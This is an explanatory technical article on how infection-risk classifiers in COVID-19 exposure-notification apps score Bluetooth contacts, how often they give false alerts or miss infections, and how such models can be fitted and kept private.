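# Reliability of machine-learning infection-risk classifiers: false positives, missed detections and online updating

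## From a recorded exposure to a health decision, and the two ways it can be wrong

An infection-risk classifier uses a record of a person's exposure to infected people to estimate the chance that they caught the infection, and the estimate determines whether to alert them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies put such classifiers into smartphone apps that used exposure notification, in which phones record one another over Bluetooth and later alert users who spent time near someone who has since tested positive. Agencies generally chose the numbers in the scoring formula by hand, with advice from experts. A machine-learning version fits those numbers, or a more flexible model, to past exposures and the test results that followed.

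The NHS COVID-19 app, used in England and Wales, ran on 13 to 18 million phones a day during 2021. In *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023) used the app's data to compare its risk estimates with later positive tests. Contact-tracing apps left little evidence about updating a model while it is in use, and the best evidence on that comes from prediction models in hospitals.

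The COVID-19 apps no longer send these alerts. The NHS app closed on 27 April 2023 (*NHS COVID-19 app statistics*), and Apple and Google turned off the system built into their phones from 18 September 2023 (Halai, *Google & Apple have shut down Exposure Notifications*). The apps' data still matter because they link millions of measured exposures to later test results, and a health agency facing a new respiratory epidemic would need that kind of knowledge within weeks.

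### One exposure, step by step

Suppose two strangers with the app sit two metres apart on a train for 25 minutes. Each phone periodically broadcasts a Bluetooth message containing its transmission strength and a random identifier, which changes about every ten minutes and reveals nothing about the phone's owner. The other phone stores the message and compares the strength on arrival with the strength on sending. The signal usually weakens with distance, so the difference gives a rough estimate of how far apart the phones were. GAO's *Exposure Notification* (2021), a technology assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, describes these steps and the ones that follow.

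Two days later one of the passengers tests positive and becomes the index case, the person with confirmed infection whose contacts need assessing. The health authority issues a code that verifies the result, and the index case decides whether to enter it in the app. If they do, their phone uploads the data that lets other phones recognise its recent messages. In the Google and Apple system, which all 26 US states and territories with an app were using by June 2021, each user's own phone does the matching. Some other countries did the matching on a central server. Either way, the match makes the second passenger a contact, meaning a person recorded as exposed to an index case.

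The app then computes a risk score from distance, duration and how infectious the index case probably was on the day. The NHS app divided each exposure into windows of at most 30 minutes and scored each one separately. On the scale that Ferretti and colleagues use, 15 minutes at two metres from a case of ordinary infectiousness scores 1, so the train journey scores about 1.7. The notification threshold, above which the app alerted a contact, was 1.11, so the second passenger gets an alert.

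Masks and open windows affect the real risk, but GAO notes that the apps did not take them into account.

The response expected after an alert varied by country. In the UK, it could be quarantine. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* (Chow, Lim and colleagues, 2023) examines that country's national system, TraceTogether. An automatic warning there legally obliged the recipient to test negative before leaving home on each of a set number of days. In US states, the message usually advised testing, watching for symptoms and staying at home, and officials rarely learned what recipients did next. Seven of the nine states whose officials GAO interviewed did not track whether alerted users got tested.

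The classifier covers only the middle of this chain, from the stored record to the alert. If either passenger had lacked the app, or the index case had not entered the code, the classifier would have had nothing to score. Those losses can be large. Geenen, Raymenants and colleagues (2023), in *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium*, estimated that only 4.3% of exposed contacts among students in Leuven received an alert. The measures below describe errors only on contacts the app recorded, so a system can score well on them and still reach few people.

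### Four outcomes and five measures

Each recorded contact either caught the infection or did not, and either got an alert or did not. An infected contact with an alert is a true positive. An uninfected contact with an alert is a false positive, or false alarm. An infected contact without an alert is a missed detection, which statisticians call a false negative, and an uninfected contact without one is a true negative. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, define the standard measures for medical prediction models, and three of them come straight from these counts:

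- Sensitivity is the share of infected contacts who get an alert: true positives divided by all infected contacts.
- The false positive rate is the share of uninfected contacts who get an alert: false positives divided by all uninfected contacts. Many papers report specificity instead, which is one minus this number.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerted contacts who are infected: true positives divided by all alerts.

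Sensitivity and the false positive rate measure how often the model alerts people who are infected and people who are not, but nobody knows which group a person belongs to at the moment of the alert. Positive predictive value is the probability that a person who receives an alert is infected. It is therefore the relevant measure for someone reading an alert on their phone, and Van Calster and colleagues call it the more clinically relevant for the same reason.

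All three measures change when the agency moves the notification threshold. Lowering it alerts more infected contacts and more uninfected ones. The other two measure the quality of the risk estimates and don't depend on a threshold.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen infected person a higher risk than a randomly chosen uninfected one. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Ferretti and colleagues reached 0.73 on the NHS data using only the duration of exposure and the local level of infection, and more elaborate machine-learning models did at most marginally better.

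Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a 5% risk to each of 1,000 people, about 50 of them should turn out to be infected. AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks people. If every predicted risk were divided by 100, the AUC would stay the same, but an app with a threshold of 5% would stop alerting anyone. Milder miscalibration occurs in practice. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was high, at 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than the predicted risks implied.

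### The same classifier at three levels of infection

A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, applied to 100,000 contacts of whom 3% are infected, would alert 2,400 of the 3,000 infected contacts and miss 600. It would also alert 19,400 of the 97,000 uninfected contacts, so 11% of the 21,800 alerts would go to infected people. The other columns show results for the same classifier in groups where infection is rarer or more common.

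| Per 100,000 contacts | 1% infected | 3% infected | 10% infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected contacts | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct alerts (true positives) | 800 | 2,400 | 8,000 |
| Missed detections | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |
| False alerts (false positives) | 19,800 | 19,400 | 18,000 |
| Uninfected and not alerted | 79,200 | 77,600 | 72,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.9% | 11.0% | 30.8% |

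Sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in all three columns. When 1% of people are infected, about 25 of every 26 alerts are false, and users could fairly conclude that the app is useless. At 10%, nearly one alert in three is correct. The classifier looks more reliable when infection is more common among the people it assesses, so a positive predictive value measured in one month or city will not carry over to another.

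An alert multiplies a contact's odds of infection by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 80%/20%, or 4. If 3% of contacts are infected, an alert raises the odds from 3:97 to 12:97, which is an 11% probability of infection. The classifier determines only the multiplier, since the starting odds depend on the epidemic. For half of all alerts to be correct when 3% of contacts are infected, the false positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 2.5% with no loss of sensitivity.

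Missed detections, by contrast, rise tenfold from the first column to the last, although the classifier still catches 80% of infected contacts. A contact who gets no alert when 10% of contacts are infected has a 2.7% chance of infection, not far below the 3.9% chance for a contact who gets an alert when 1% are infected. If an app sends the same two messages throughout an epidemic, the infection risk behind each message will therefore vary considerably.

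Overall accuracy, the share of contacts the classifier sorts correctly, does not show any of this because it is 80% in every column. In the middle column, alerting nobody would give an accuracy of 97%.

The 80% and 20% are round numbers for illustration, and are probably optimistic. A model that only sorted contacts into two groups at those rates would have an AUC of 0.80, while Ferretti and colleagues found 0.73. The comparison is loose because their data covered only contacts who had already scored above the app's threshold, which left out the easy low-risk cases.

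### Who pays for each error

A false alert first affects the person who receives it, and GAO lists unnecessary tests and quarantine among the effects. If all 19,400 false positives in the middle column stayed at home for 14 days, a standard COVID-19 quarantine at one stage, they would lose about 270,000 days, or 113 for each infected contact caught. Someone without sick pay would lose income for those days. In the UK, phone alerts and human contact tracers together produced more than 20 million notifications and quarantine requests, peaking above 1.5 million a week in July 2021. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in November 2026 that too little financial and practical support had made it harder for people to comply with isolation rules, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Singapore attached testing rather than quarantine to its automatic warnings, partly because Bluetooth passes through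 walls and the system could be expected to mistake some neighbours for contacts, and testing imposed less on them.

Enough false alerts can also lead to undetected infections later. GAO warns that false alerts can erode confidence until people use the app less or stop. The app records an exposure only if both phones are running it, so the share of encounters it can record is roughly the square of the share of people using it. If uptake fell from 40% to 30%, the recordable share would fall from 16% to 9%. People whose infections are missed this way do not appear in the error statistics, because the app has no record of them.

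A missed detection also harms the contact. GAO describes a false sense of security, and a person who does not suspect infection has less reason to test. That can delay treatment, because people eligible for COVID-19 treatment had to report a test result before the NHS could contact them about it, according to the *NHS COVID-19 app* user guide. Most of the harm, though, falls on the people the unaware contact goes on to infect. The benefits of working alerts give an indirect indication of its scale. Scientists at Oxford and Warwick estimated that the English and Welsh app prevented around 1 million cases, 44,000 hospitalisations and 9,600 deaths in its first year, according to the UK government's *NHS COVID-19 app* page.

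False positives and missed detections largely affect different people, since the person quarantined unnecessarily is seldom the one whom a missed contact would have infected. How many unnecessary quarantines are worth accepting to avoid one missed contact cannot be determined from measures of accuracy.

### Close to a case, or infected by one

Researchers have used two different standards to decide whether an alert was false. One is whether the person was really close to a case, and the other is whether the person was really infected.

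GAO's account of errors uses the first standard, closeness. Its example of a false positive is an alert sent to someone who was far from the infected person or behind a physical barrier. Engineers can check closeness with a tape measure and a clock, so it was the natural test before launch. In August 2020 the University of Oxford (2020) announced estimates for the NHS app of a 69% true positive rate and a 45% false positive rate, where a true contact meant someone within two metres for longer than 15 minutes. In the odds arithmetic above, an alert from such an app would multiply the odds that a contact was genuine by only about 1.5. Contact tracers can check closeness too. In *Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales*, Vogt, Haire and colleagues report that public health staff reviewed 205 contacts suggested by Australia's COVIDSafe app, of which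 79 (39%) met the official definition of a close contact.

Geenen and colleagues checked app alerts against infection instead. Among Leuven students who came for a test only because of an alert, 5.0% were infected, compared with 9.8% of students whom human tracers had contacted and who did not use the app. The Australian app's 39% and the Belgian app's 5.0% are positive predictive values for different questions, so the roughly eightfold difference does not show that the Australian app is more trustworthy.

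Most people who spend time near a case do not catch the infection, so an app's error rate depends heavily on whether its alerts are checked against contact or infection. Ferretti and colleagues found that the probability of a transmission later confirmed by a reported positive test rose at first by about 1.1% per hour of exposure. An app that measured distance and time perfectly, and alerted everyone who had spent an hour near a case, would make no errors in identifying contacts, but most of its alerts would go to uninfected people.

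An infection-risk classifier should be judged against whether people are actually infected, because infection is the reason for a test or a quarantine. Infection is harder to observe, and researchers know it only through the label, the recorded outcome used to train or test a model. For these apps, the label was usually a test result that the user chose to report. Of the 7 million alerted contacts in the NHS data, 240,000 (3.4%) later reported a positive test. In Singapore, 3.6% of the 346,588 automatic warnings preceded a positive test. Both figures are positive predictive values, so they can be compared with the bottom row of the table, where they are closest to the 1% column. But the NHS figure is certainly too low. Infections among UK adults in that period outnumbered confirmed cases by two or three to one. If the same gap held among app users, the true share would be between 7% and 10%,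 close to the 3% column.

A positive test also does not prove that the alert was right about the exposure. The contact may have caught the virus at home or at work, in an encounter the app did not record. The chance of infection from unrecorded exposures is called the background risk, and these infections count in the classifier's favour when they coincide with an alert.

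## Computing an infection probability from exposure records

When a phone finds a match with an index case, its record of the encounter contains only some Bluetooth signal readings, their times, and a code for how infectious the index case probably was that day. The app turns these into a risk score, which a further formula can convert into a probability of infection. Deployed apps generally skipped that conversion and compared the score itself with the notification threshold. For a single exposure this gives the same alerts, because a higher score always means a higher probability. But an agency needs the probability to account for background risk or to check calibration.

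### Signal loss as a measure of distance

Attenuation is the loss of signal strength between the two phones, corrected for the model of phone. The unit is the decibel (dB), and each extra 10 dB means a tenth as much power arrived.

Average attenuation rises slowly with distance. *Risk score learning for COVID-19 contact tracing apps* (Murphy, Kumar and Serghiou, 2021) uses a curve that earlier researchers fitted to laboratory data, with a mean attenuation of e^3.92 × d^0.21 dB at d metres. That gives 50 dB at one metre, 58 dB at two and 67 dB at four, so only about 9 dB separates two metres from four. *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection* (Leith and Farrell, 2020) found that readings between the same two seats often changed by 10 dB when different people sat in them. On the curve, a 10 dB error in either direction would make a phone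 two metres away appear to be 0.8 or 4.3 metres away.

The readings are also sparse. Phones broadcast about four times a second but listen only every few minutes. In the NHS app they listened for about four seconds every 3.6 minutes on average, according to the NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020). A 15-minute encounter therefore produces about four brief samples.

### The Google and Apple score

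The Google and Apple system sorts the minutes of an exposure into four buckets by signal attenuation, without converting the signal into metres. The health authority chooses the bucket boundaries and gives each bucket a weight from 0 to 2.5. *Modeling Probability of Alert of Bluetooth Low Energy-Based Automatic Exposure Notifications* (Gettliffe, 2022) lists two sets of values that an expert workshop proposed in November 2020: the "Narrower Net", which favours fewer false alerts, and the "Wider Net", which favours fewer missed contacts.

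| Setting | Closest bucket | Near | Medium | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower Net | below 55 dB: 1.5 | 55–63 dB: 1.0 | 63–70 dB: 0.4 | above 70 dB: 0 |
| Wider Net | below 55 dB: 2.0 | 55–70 dB: 1.0 | 70–80 dB: 0.25 | above 80 dB: 0 |

Most US states and territories with an app adopted these values or similar ones, according to Schiefelbein, Ishikawa and colleagues (2022) in *Automated Contact Tracing Assessment*.

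A 20-minute exposure in which four scans, five minutes apart, read 60, 60, 66 and 74 dB counts as 5 + 5 + 2 + 0 = 12 weighted minutes under the Narrower Net and 5 + 5 + 5 + 1.25 = 16.25 under the Wider Net. If the threshold were 15 weighted minutes, the contact would get an alert in a state using the Wider Net but not in one using the Narrower Net. The buckets also amplify noise near their edges. Under the Narrower Net, a reading that rises from 62 to 64 dB loses 60% of its weight, although 2 dB is far smaller than the usual error.

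The other factor is the infectiousness of the index case, which depends mainly on the number of days between the first symptoms and the encounter. Google and Apple considered it a security risk to send that number to other people's phones, so the system reduces it to three levels: none, standard and high. The health authority decides which days belong to each level and what weight the standard and high levels carry. "None" always has a weight of zero. For index cases without symptoms, the authority can count from an earlier date than the positive test, and Murphy and colleagues shift it back by seven days. The full score for one exposure is then:

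risk score = (sum over buckets of minutes × bucket weight) × infectiousness weight

Because the formula multiplies its factors, an error in one of them changes the score by the same proportion. If an index case misremembers when the symptoms began, and this moves the encounter into the "none" level, the score is zero even if the two people spent the evening at the same table.

### From a score to a probability

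The conversion to a probability comes from research on how the chance of infection depends on the dose of a pathogen. Suppose that every unit of score carries the same small chance of infection, independently of the others. Each further unit then shrinks the chance of escaping infection by the same proportion, so the chance of escape is exp(−μ × score), and

probability of infection = 1 − exp(−μ × score)

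The constant μ is the chance of infection per unit of score when the score is small. Researchers can learn it, along with the weights, from past exposures and test results. On the NHS app's scale, Ferretti and colleagues estimated a risk of about 0.3% per unit, counting only infections that users later reported. With μ at 0.003, a score of 1 gives a probability of 0.3% and a score of 20 gives 5.8%. At a score of 200, multiplying by μ would give 60%, but the formula gives 45% because a person can be infected only once.

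Most contacts have several exposures, some of which the app did not record. To escape infection, a person has to escape it in every recorded exposure and also in everyday life. If pn is the probability from the nth exposure and p0 is the background risk, the overall probability is

1 − (1 − p0) × the product of all (1 − pn)

A contact with a background risk of 2% and three exposures that each score 1 has an infection probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.997, or 2.9%. More than two-thirds of that is background risk, unrelated to the index case. With the exponential formula, multiplying the chances of escaping infection is the same as adding the scores, so three exposures that each score 1 carry the same risk as one that scores 3.

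Ferretti and colleagues used test reports from other app users in the same area to estimate each alerted contact's background risk. They took the daily share of those users who had no recent alert and reported a positive test, added it up over the 14 days after the alert, and multiplied the total by a coefficient fitted to the data. The estimate therefore rises and falls with the local epidemic, but it is the same for a nurse and for someone who works at home in the same town.

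The assumption that exposures act independently is also only approximate, because a vaccinated person is better protected in every exposure and a poorly ventilated office is risky all day. Since the score ignores ventilation, it will tend to miss infections in poorly ventilated rooms and raise false alerts in well-ventilated ones. Ferretti and colleagues call the lack of such context the main limitation of their analysis.

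### The NHS version, with worked scores

The NHS app estimated a distance from the signal and then applied a rule from the physics of respiratory droplets and aerosols. The proximity score is constant below one metre and falls with the square of the distance beyond it. An exposure to a highly infectious index case counts 2.5 times as much as one at the standard level. With the scale set so that 15 minutes at two metres scores 1, the rule for a single exposure window is

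score = (minutes ÷ 15) × (4 ÷ distance²) × infectiousness

where any distance under one metre counts as one metre and infectiousness is 1 or 2.5. The highest possible score for a window is 20: 30 minutes within a metre of a highly infectious person. The table uses μ = 0.003 for the last column, which again counts only reported infections.

| Distance | Minutes | Infectiousness | Score | Alert (above 1.11)? | Probability of infection |
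|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 10 | standard | 1.19 | yes | 0.35% |
| 2 m | 15 | standard | 1.00 | no | 0.30% |
| 3 m | 30 | standard | 0.89 | no | 0.27% |
| 3 m | 30 | high | 2.22 | yes | 0.66% |

Two metres for 15 minutes was the usual definition of a close contact, but at standard infectiousness it is not quite enough to trigger an alert. That takes nearly 17 minutes at two metres, or a little over four minutes at one metre. Contacts just above and just below the threshold carry almost the same risk. The first contact in the table gets an alert and the second does not, although their probabilities differ by only about one in 2,000. A contact of 30 minutes at three metres is clearly below the threshold at standard infectiousness but reaches twice the threshold if the index case is highly infectious, so the infectiousness code can matter more than a metre of distance.

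The app sent an alert only if a single window crossed the threshold of 1.11, and it did not add windows together. At standard infectiousness, a window beyond about 2.7 metres cannot reach that threshold, because a window lasts at most 30 minutes. Someone who works three metres from an index case for eight hours has 16 windows scoring 0.89 each, or 14.2 in total, which implies a 4.2% probability of infection, but gets no alert. A stranger who sits two metres from the same person for 17 minutes gets an alert at a probability of 0.34%. Even a perfect distance sensor would not prevent the worker's missed detection, because the rule causes it. The 4.2% figure assumes that the 0.3% rate also holds for windows below the threshold, which phones never sent to the researchers. Ferretti and colleagues expect infections from many low-scoring exposures to matter in some settings but think they are unlikely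 to be a major driver of the epidemic.

In the NHS description from October 2020, the app instead adds up the scores from all of a day's interactions with the same index case and compares the total with the threshold. Under that rule, an hour at three metres would score 1.78 and trigger an alert. Ferretti and colleagues, who analysed data from April 2021 onwards, describe the app checking each window separately. The worked scores above follow their account.

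### How wrong the Bluetooth readings are

Public transport was one of the main reasons for building these apps, since passengers can't name the strangers they sat beside. But the Bluetooth signal works worst there, because metal walls, floors and ceilings reflect it. Leith and Farrell gave seven people identical phones, seated them in a Dublin tram for three 15-minute sessions and collected readings for 108 pairs of positions, about half of them less than two metres apart. They found no clear relation between attenuation and distance. Along the aisle, attenuation rose at first, then fell beyond three metres.

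They then applied the alert rules of three national apps to the readings. The Swiss rule counted minutes below 50 dB in full and minutes between 50 and 55 dB at half weight, and required a total of more than 15. It triggered no alerts. The Italian rule required 15 minutes below 73 dB, and nearly any signal counted because the phones could barely register one weaker than 75 dB. It triggered alerts for about 50% of pairs within two metres and about 50% of pairs further apart. The German rule triggered alerts for 9% of each group at the app's ten-minute setting. According to the paper's abstract, it triggered none, but that matches the results only for a 15-minute setting. When close and distant pairs get alerts equally often, an alert does not change the odds of a genuine contact. Moving the threshold would only have traded missed detections for false positives.

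*Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection* (Leith and Farrell, 2021) reports an earlier test by the same researchers on a double-decker bus. All 60 pairs of phone positions were within two metres for 15 minutes, so every pair should have triggered an alert. The Swiss rule again detected none, and a simpler rule with a 70 dB cut-off detected 5%, or 8% when the required time was reduced to ten minutes. The study can measure only missed detections because it included no distant pairs. The test also took place before Google changed its calibration in June 2020. The conversion formulas in the two papers imply that the newer software would read the same signal as about 12 dB less attenuated, so the simpler rule would probably have missed fewer pairs after the update.

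A more sensitive setting missed few close contacts but produced many false positives. *COVID-19 Exposure Notification in Simulated Real-World Environments* (Schiefelbein, Gervin and colleagues, 2022) reports MIT Lincoln Laboratory's tests of the University of Arizona's app in nine staged scenes, including lectures, parties, a bus and a train. Mannequins covered in radio-absorbing foam stood in for most of the people, with phones in hands, pockets and bags. Of 2,991 pairs of phones, 15% had been within six feet for at least 15 minutes. The app gave a "high" alert for 93.5% of these pairs and 61% of the others, so an alert multiplied the odds of a close contact by about 1.5. Oxford's early estimates for the NHS app gave a similar figure. The Arizona setting therefore found many more close contacts, but each alert was no more informative. The team had entered every index case as highly infectious,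 and a standard case would have triggered fewer alerts, both correct and false.

In a simulated bus queue, the high alert caught 59% of close contacts and wrongly alerted 11% of the rest. On a shuttle bus, it caught 98% of close contacts but wrongly alerted 90% of the rest. The difference is partly due to exposure time. The queue exposures lasted 10 to 30 minutes, while the shuttle ride lasted 44 minutes, long enough for distant passengers to build up a score.

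Gettliffe separated some of the causes by modelling the probability of an alert from laboratory readings. With no body between the phones, both the Narrower Net and Wider Net settings alerted people who had been within six feet for 15 minutes, plus some people further away. One body in between reduced false alerts but increased missed contacts. With two bodies in between, as when people stand back to back looking at their phones, hardly anyone got an alert at any distance.

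Scanning at intervals adds error to the measured duration of a contact. With a scan every five minutes, a six-minute contact has an 80% chance of producing one scan and a 20% chance of producing two. In Gettliffe's model, 34% of scans at six feet with a clear path fall in the Wider Net's closest bucket, which has double weight, and 66% fall in the next. A single scan can't reach 15 weighted minutes, but two scans will if at least one falls in the closest bucket. The six-minute contact therefore has about an 11% chance of triggering an alert, although the official definition requires 15 minutes.

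| Source of noise | Effect on the reading | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies between the phones | Contact seems further away | Missed detection |
| Clear path over a long distance | Contact seems closer | False positive |
| Reflection from metal surfaces | Signal no longer tracks distance | Either, depending on the threshold |
| Thin wall or window between people | Signal arrives although air may not | False positive |
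| Way of holding the phone | Shifts of up to about 10 dB both ways | Either |
| Poor calibration of a phone model | Constant shift for that model | Either, always the same one for a given pair |
| Radio interference | Lost messages shorten the recorded time | Missed detection |
| Minutes between scans | Duration rounds up or down | Either |

Phones in pockets and bags should belong in the first row with bodies, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two passengers on the tram moved their phones to a trouser pocket for the last session, and attenuation showed no consistent change. In the Lincoln Laboratory scenes, scores were higher overall when neither phone was in a pocket or bag.

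All these tests measure closeness, so they can't show how often alerts missed an infection. A score that estimates distance poorly can still have some value for predicting infection, as the NHS data later showed, because duration matters so much. Ferretti and colleagues found duration to be the more important predictor, and phones measure time much better than distance. Random errors also partly average out over a long exposure, although errors caused by a fixed obstacle, such as a seatmate's body, do not. A short tram ride is close to the worst case because the exposure is brief and the errors have little time to average out.

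Schiefelbein and colleagues conclude that Bluetooth was "only a coarse estimator of distance" and that reducing false positives without missing more contacts would require additional information about each encounter. They suggest measuring distance with ultra-wideband radio, detecting whether a user is indoors, and gauging ventilation with carbon dioxide sensors. The last two would address errors in the infection-risk estimate that remain even when the distance is correct.

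### Inferring risk across the whole contact network

The scores above all start from a confirmed index case, so if nobody in a chain of infection has tested positive, everyone in it has a score of zero. *CRISP* (Herbrich, Rastogi and Vollgraf, 2020) instead estimates the state of every person on every day from the full list of contacts and test results.

In their model a person is always in one of four states: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet contagious), infectious or recovered. As in the rule for several exposures, the chance that a susceptible person escapes infection on a given day is 1 − p0 multiplied by a factor of one minus the transmission probability for each contact with an infectious person. Here, though, nobody knows for certain which contacts were infectious. Tests give evidence about this but can be wrong, so the model includes the probability of a negative result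 in an infectious person and the probability of a positive result in anyone else.

A whole population has far too many possible infection histories to list, so the researchers use Gibbs sampling, a method of drawing random samples from a complicated distribution. The computer starts with a guess about everyone's infection history. It then picks one person and redraws their entire history at random, in proportion to how well each possible history fits their tests and their contacts' current histories. After many rounds over the whole population, it estimates a person's risk on a given day as the share of samples in which they are infectious that day.

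This lets evidence travel through a network in both directions. Suppose Ben met a confirmed case and has a 2% chance of infection. He later met Carla, and if he was infected, he had a 2% chance of passing the virus to her. Carla also has a 0.1% chance of having caught it elsewhere. If Carla then tests positive, and the test is reliable and the timing fits, the probability that Ben was infected rises from 2% to about 30%, because he is one of the few plausible sources. An exposure-notification app would not warn Ben about Carla's result, because she was not yet infectious when they met. In the other direction, a negative test for Ben would lower Carla's risk.

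In simulations, Herbrich and colleagues found that testing and quarantining people according to CRISP's risk estimates slowed the spread while quarantining fewer people than policies based on contact tracing or symptoms. The method depends on a nearly complete record of contacts. If a large share of encounters is missing, the sampler must attribute infections to p0 or to the wrong contacts, and a person may get an alert because of someone else's unrecorded contact.

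### Hiding one person's status with added noise

Estimating risk across a network requires phones to pass on information about people who have not tested positive. In decentralised versions, each phone sends its owner's current score to the phones of recent contacts. *Protect Your Score* (Romijnders, Louizos and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which someone installs the app and meets only one person, the victim. Any change in the attacker's score the next day must come from the victim, so the attacker can work out the victim's score. Encryption does not prevent this, because the attacker only reads their own screen. Coarser messages, such as Google and Apple's three infectiousness levels, make the attack less precise but give no formal privacy guarantee.

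Differential privacy limits how much the displayed score can reveal about any one contact. The app adds random noise to the score before showing it. If two sets of contact scores differ for only one contact, the probability of any outcome under one set is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. At ε = 1, which experts recommend as a target, e^ε is about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

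The amount of noise needed depends on how much one contact can change the result. In the statistical method of *DNA* (Romijnders, Louizos and colleagues, 2024), one contact can change it by at most the transmission probability per contact, typically about two percentage points. If δ is one in a thousand, the standard calculation for ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. This is more than twice the largest effect any single contact could have, which protects the contact.

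The noise also causes both missed detections and false positives. Suppose an agency tests everyone whose displayed score is above 5%. Without noise, it would always test a user with a true risk of 10% and never test one with a true risk of 1%. With this much noise, on a given day it has a 16% chance of missing the first user and a 21% chance of testing the second unnecessarily. Since low-risk users far outnumber high-risk ones, most of the additional errors would be false positives.

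The researchers reduced the effect of the noise by choosing where to add it. In the 2023 method, a person's score depends on their contacts only through a product of terms for each day, so it is enough to make the product private instead of every message. The noise needed per message then shrinks as the number of contacts grows, so people with few contacts need the most. In two widely used COVID-19 simulators at ε = 1, Romijnders and colleagues report infection rates two to ten times lower than with traditional contact tracing. The traditional method, which counts contacts who tested positive, also had noise added for privacy, and the noise affects it more because one contact can change the count by a whole unit. The result therefore shows that their method is less affected by noise, but it is weak evidence of how either would compare with ordinary tracing without privacy protection.

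The 2024 paper shows the effect of privacy noise more clearly, using simulations that follow 10,000 people for 100 days and record the largest share infected at the same time. This peak was high for every method at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting, and low for most of them at ε = 30, which offers practically no privacy. At ε = 1, the statistical method alone had a peak of 52.7 infections per 1,000 people. Adding a small neural network, built so that no single contact could change its output much, reduced the peak to 6.4. The network also raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.83, so better predictions offset much of the harm from the noise.

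Test errors reduced that advantage. With a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 3%, the peaks were 130.4 per 1,000 without the network and 81.3 with it. Romijnders and colleagues also trained and tested the network on the same simulator, so its advantage would probably be smaller in a real epidemic whose contact patterns the simulator does not reproduce.

The ε = 1 guarantee applies to each released score separately. An attacker who meets the same victim every day for two weeks sees 14 noisy scores and can average out some of the noise. To give the same protection over the whole two weeks, an agency would have to add more noise to each daily score, which would cause more false positives and missed detections.

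## Fitting the model when no one knows which exposure caused the infection

Supervised learning could fit the weights and the constant μ in the risk formula to what happened to past contacts, but it needs examples that are each labeled with the correct answer. For example, a spam filter learns from emails that people have individually marked as spam or not spam.

Exposure records don't include whether each exposure caused an infection. The formula scores individual exposures, but a test result applies to a person, who may have had dozens of exposures in the two weeks before the test. The phone may not have recorded the exposure that caused the infection. Many infected people never take a test, and their records look the same as those of people who were not infected.

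### One label for many exposures

This is a multiple-instance learning problem. The training examples, called instances, are grouped into bags, and only the bags have labels. Here each bag is a person, and the instances are that person's recorded exposures. If the person was not infected, none of the exposures caused an infection. If the person was infected, at least one of them did, unless the infection came from an unrecorded exposure.

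Copying each person's label onto all of their exposures and then training as usual would make the model overestimate the risk of brief and distant contacts. Someone who had ten exposures and caught the virus in one of them would contribute nine exposures wrongly labeled as infections. Most exposures are brief and distant, so most of the mislabeled ones would be too.

The better method is to predict the person's overall probability of infection, using the rule that combines several exposures, and compare it with the person's single label. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy. If Q is the predicted probability, an infected person adds −log(Q) to the total error and an uninfected person adds −log(1 − Q). A prediction of 3% adds 3.5 if the person is infected and 0.03 if not. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the total.

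Each person's influence on those steps depends on how the error changes with their total risk. With the exponential formula, raising an uninfected person's total risk raises the error at a constant rate of 1. Raising an infected person's total risk lowers it at a rate of (1 − Q)/Q, the odds against infection under the current parameters. An infected person with a predicted risk of 20% therefore pushes the risk estimates up with a strength of 4, and one with a predicted risk of 0.3% does so with a strength of 332, enough to offset 332 uninfected people with the same record.

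An infection raises the weight of every exposure in the bag, including harmless ones. Other people's records correct this. If thousands of people had only a short bus ride and stayed well, their records lower the weight of short bus rides again, and the model gradually attributes the infection to exposures that infected people had and uninfected people did not.

Adding up scores simplifies the fit. Once the bucket boundaries are fixed, the prediction depends only on a person's total minutes in each of the four signal buckets at each of the two infectiousness levels that count. The fit is then a regression across people, with eight totals for each person. This simplification assumes that exposures act independently.

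### Infections with no recorded cause

Suppose Dana has three exposures in one week: a long dinner beside an infected friend who doesn't use the app, a few minutes in a shop queue, and a short bus ride. The infected people in the queue and on the bus do use the app. Dana catches the virus at the dinner and reports a positive test. The app has a record of the queue, the bus ride and her positive test, but not of the dinner.

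Suppose 1,000 people each have a record of one queue and one bus ride, and each of these exposures carries a true risk of 0.1%. About two people would catch the virus from them. If unrecorded exposures infect another 18, a model without background risk has to attribute all 20 infections to the recorded exposures, so it estimates the risk of each exposure at about 1%, ten times the true value. For a new contact with ten such exposures, the model would estimate a risk of nearly 10% from them, when the true figure is 1%, and an agency that alerts people above 5% would send a false alarm.

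Adding a background risk to the model helps because an unexplained infection no longer looks so surprising. With a background risk of 2%, the person whose recorded exposure carries a 0.3% risk pulls with a strength of about 43 instead of 332, and most of that pull goes into raising the background estimate. The difficulty is that the background risk itself has to come from the data. Among the 1,000 people with identical records, a 1.8% background with harmless exposures produces the same number of infections as no background with dangerous ones. The two accounts differ only for people with more exposures:

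| Recorded exposures per person | Infected, if background is 1.8% and each exposure adds 0.1% | Infected, if background is zero and each exposure adds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 18.2% |

An agency therefore needs records from people with very different amounts of exposure, ideally including people with none. An app that uploads data only for contacts above its notification threshold does not supply records from unexposed people. This is one reason to estimate background risk from other users' test reports, as the NHS analysis did.

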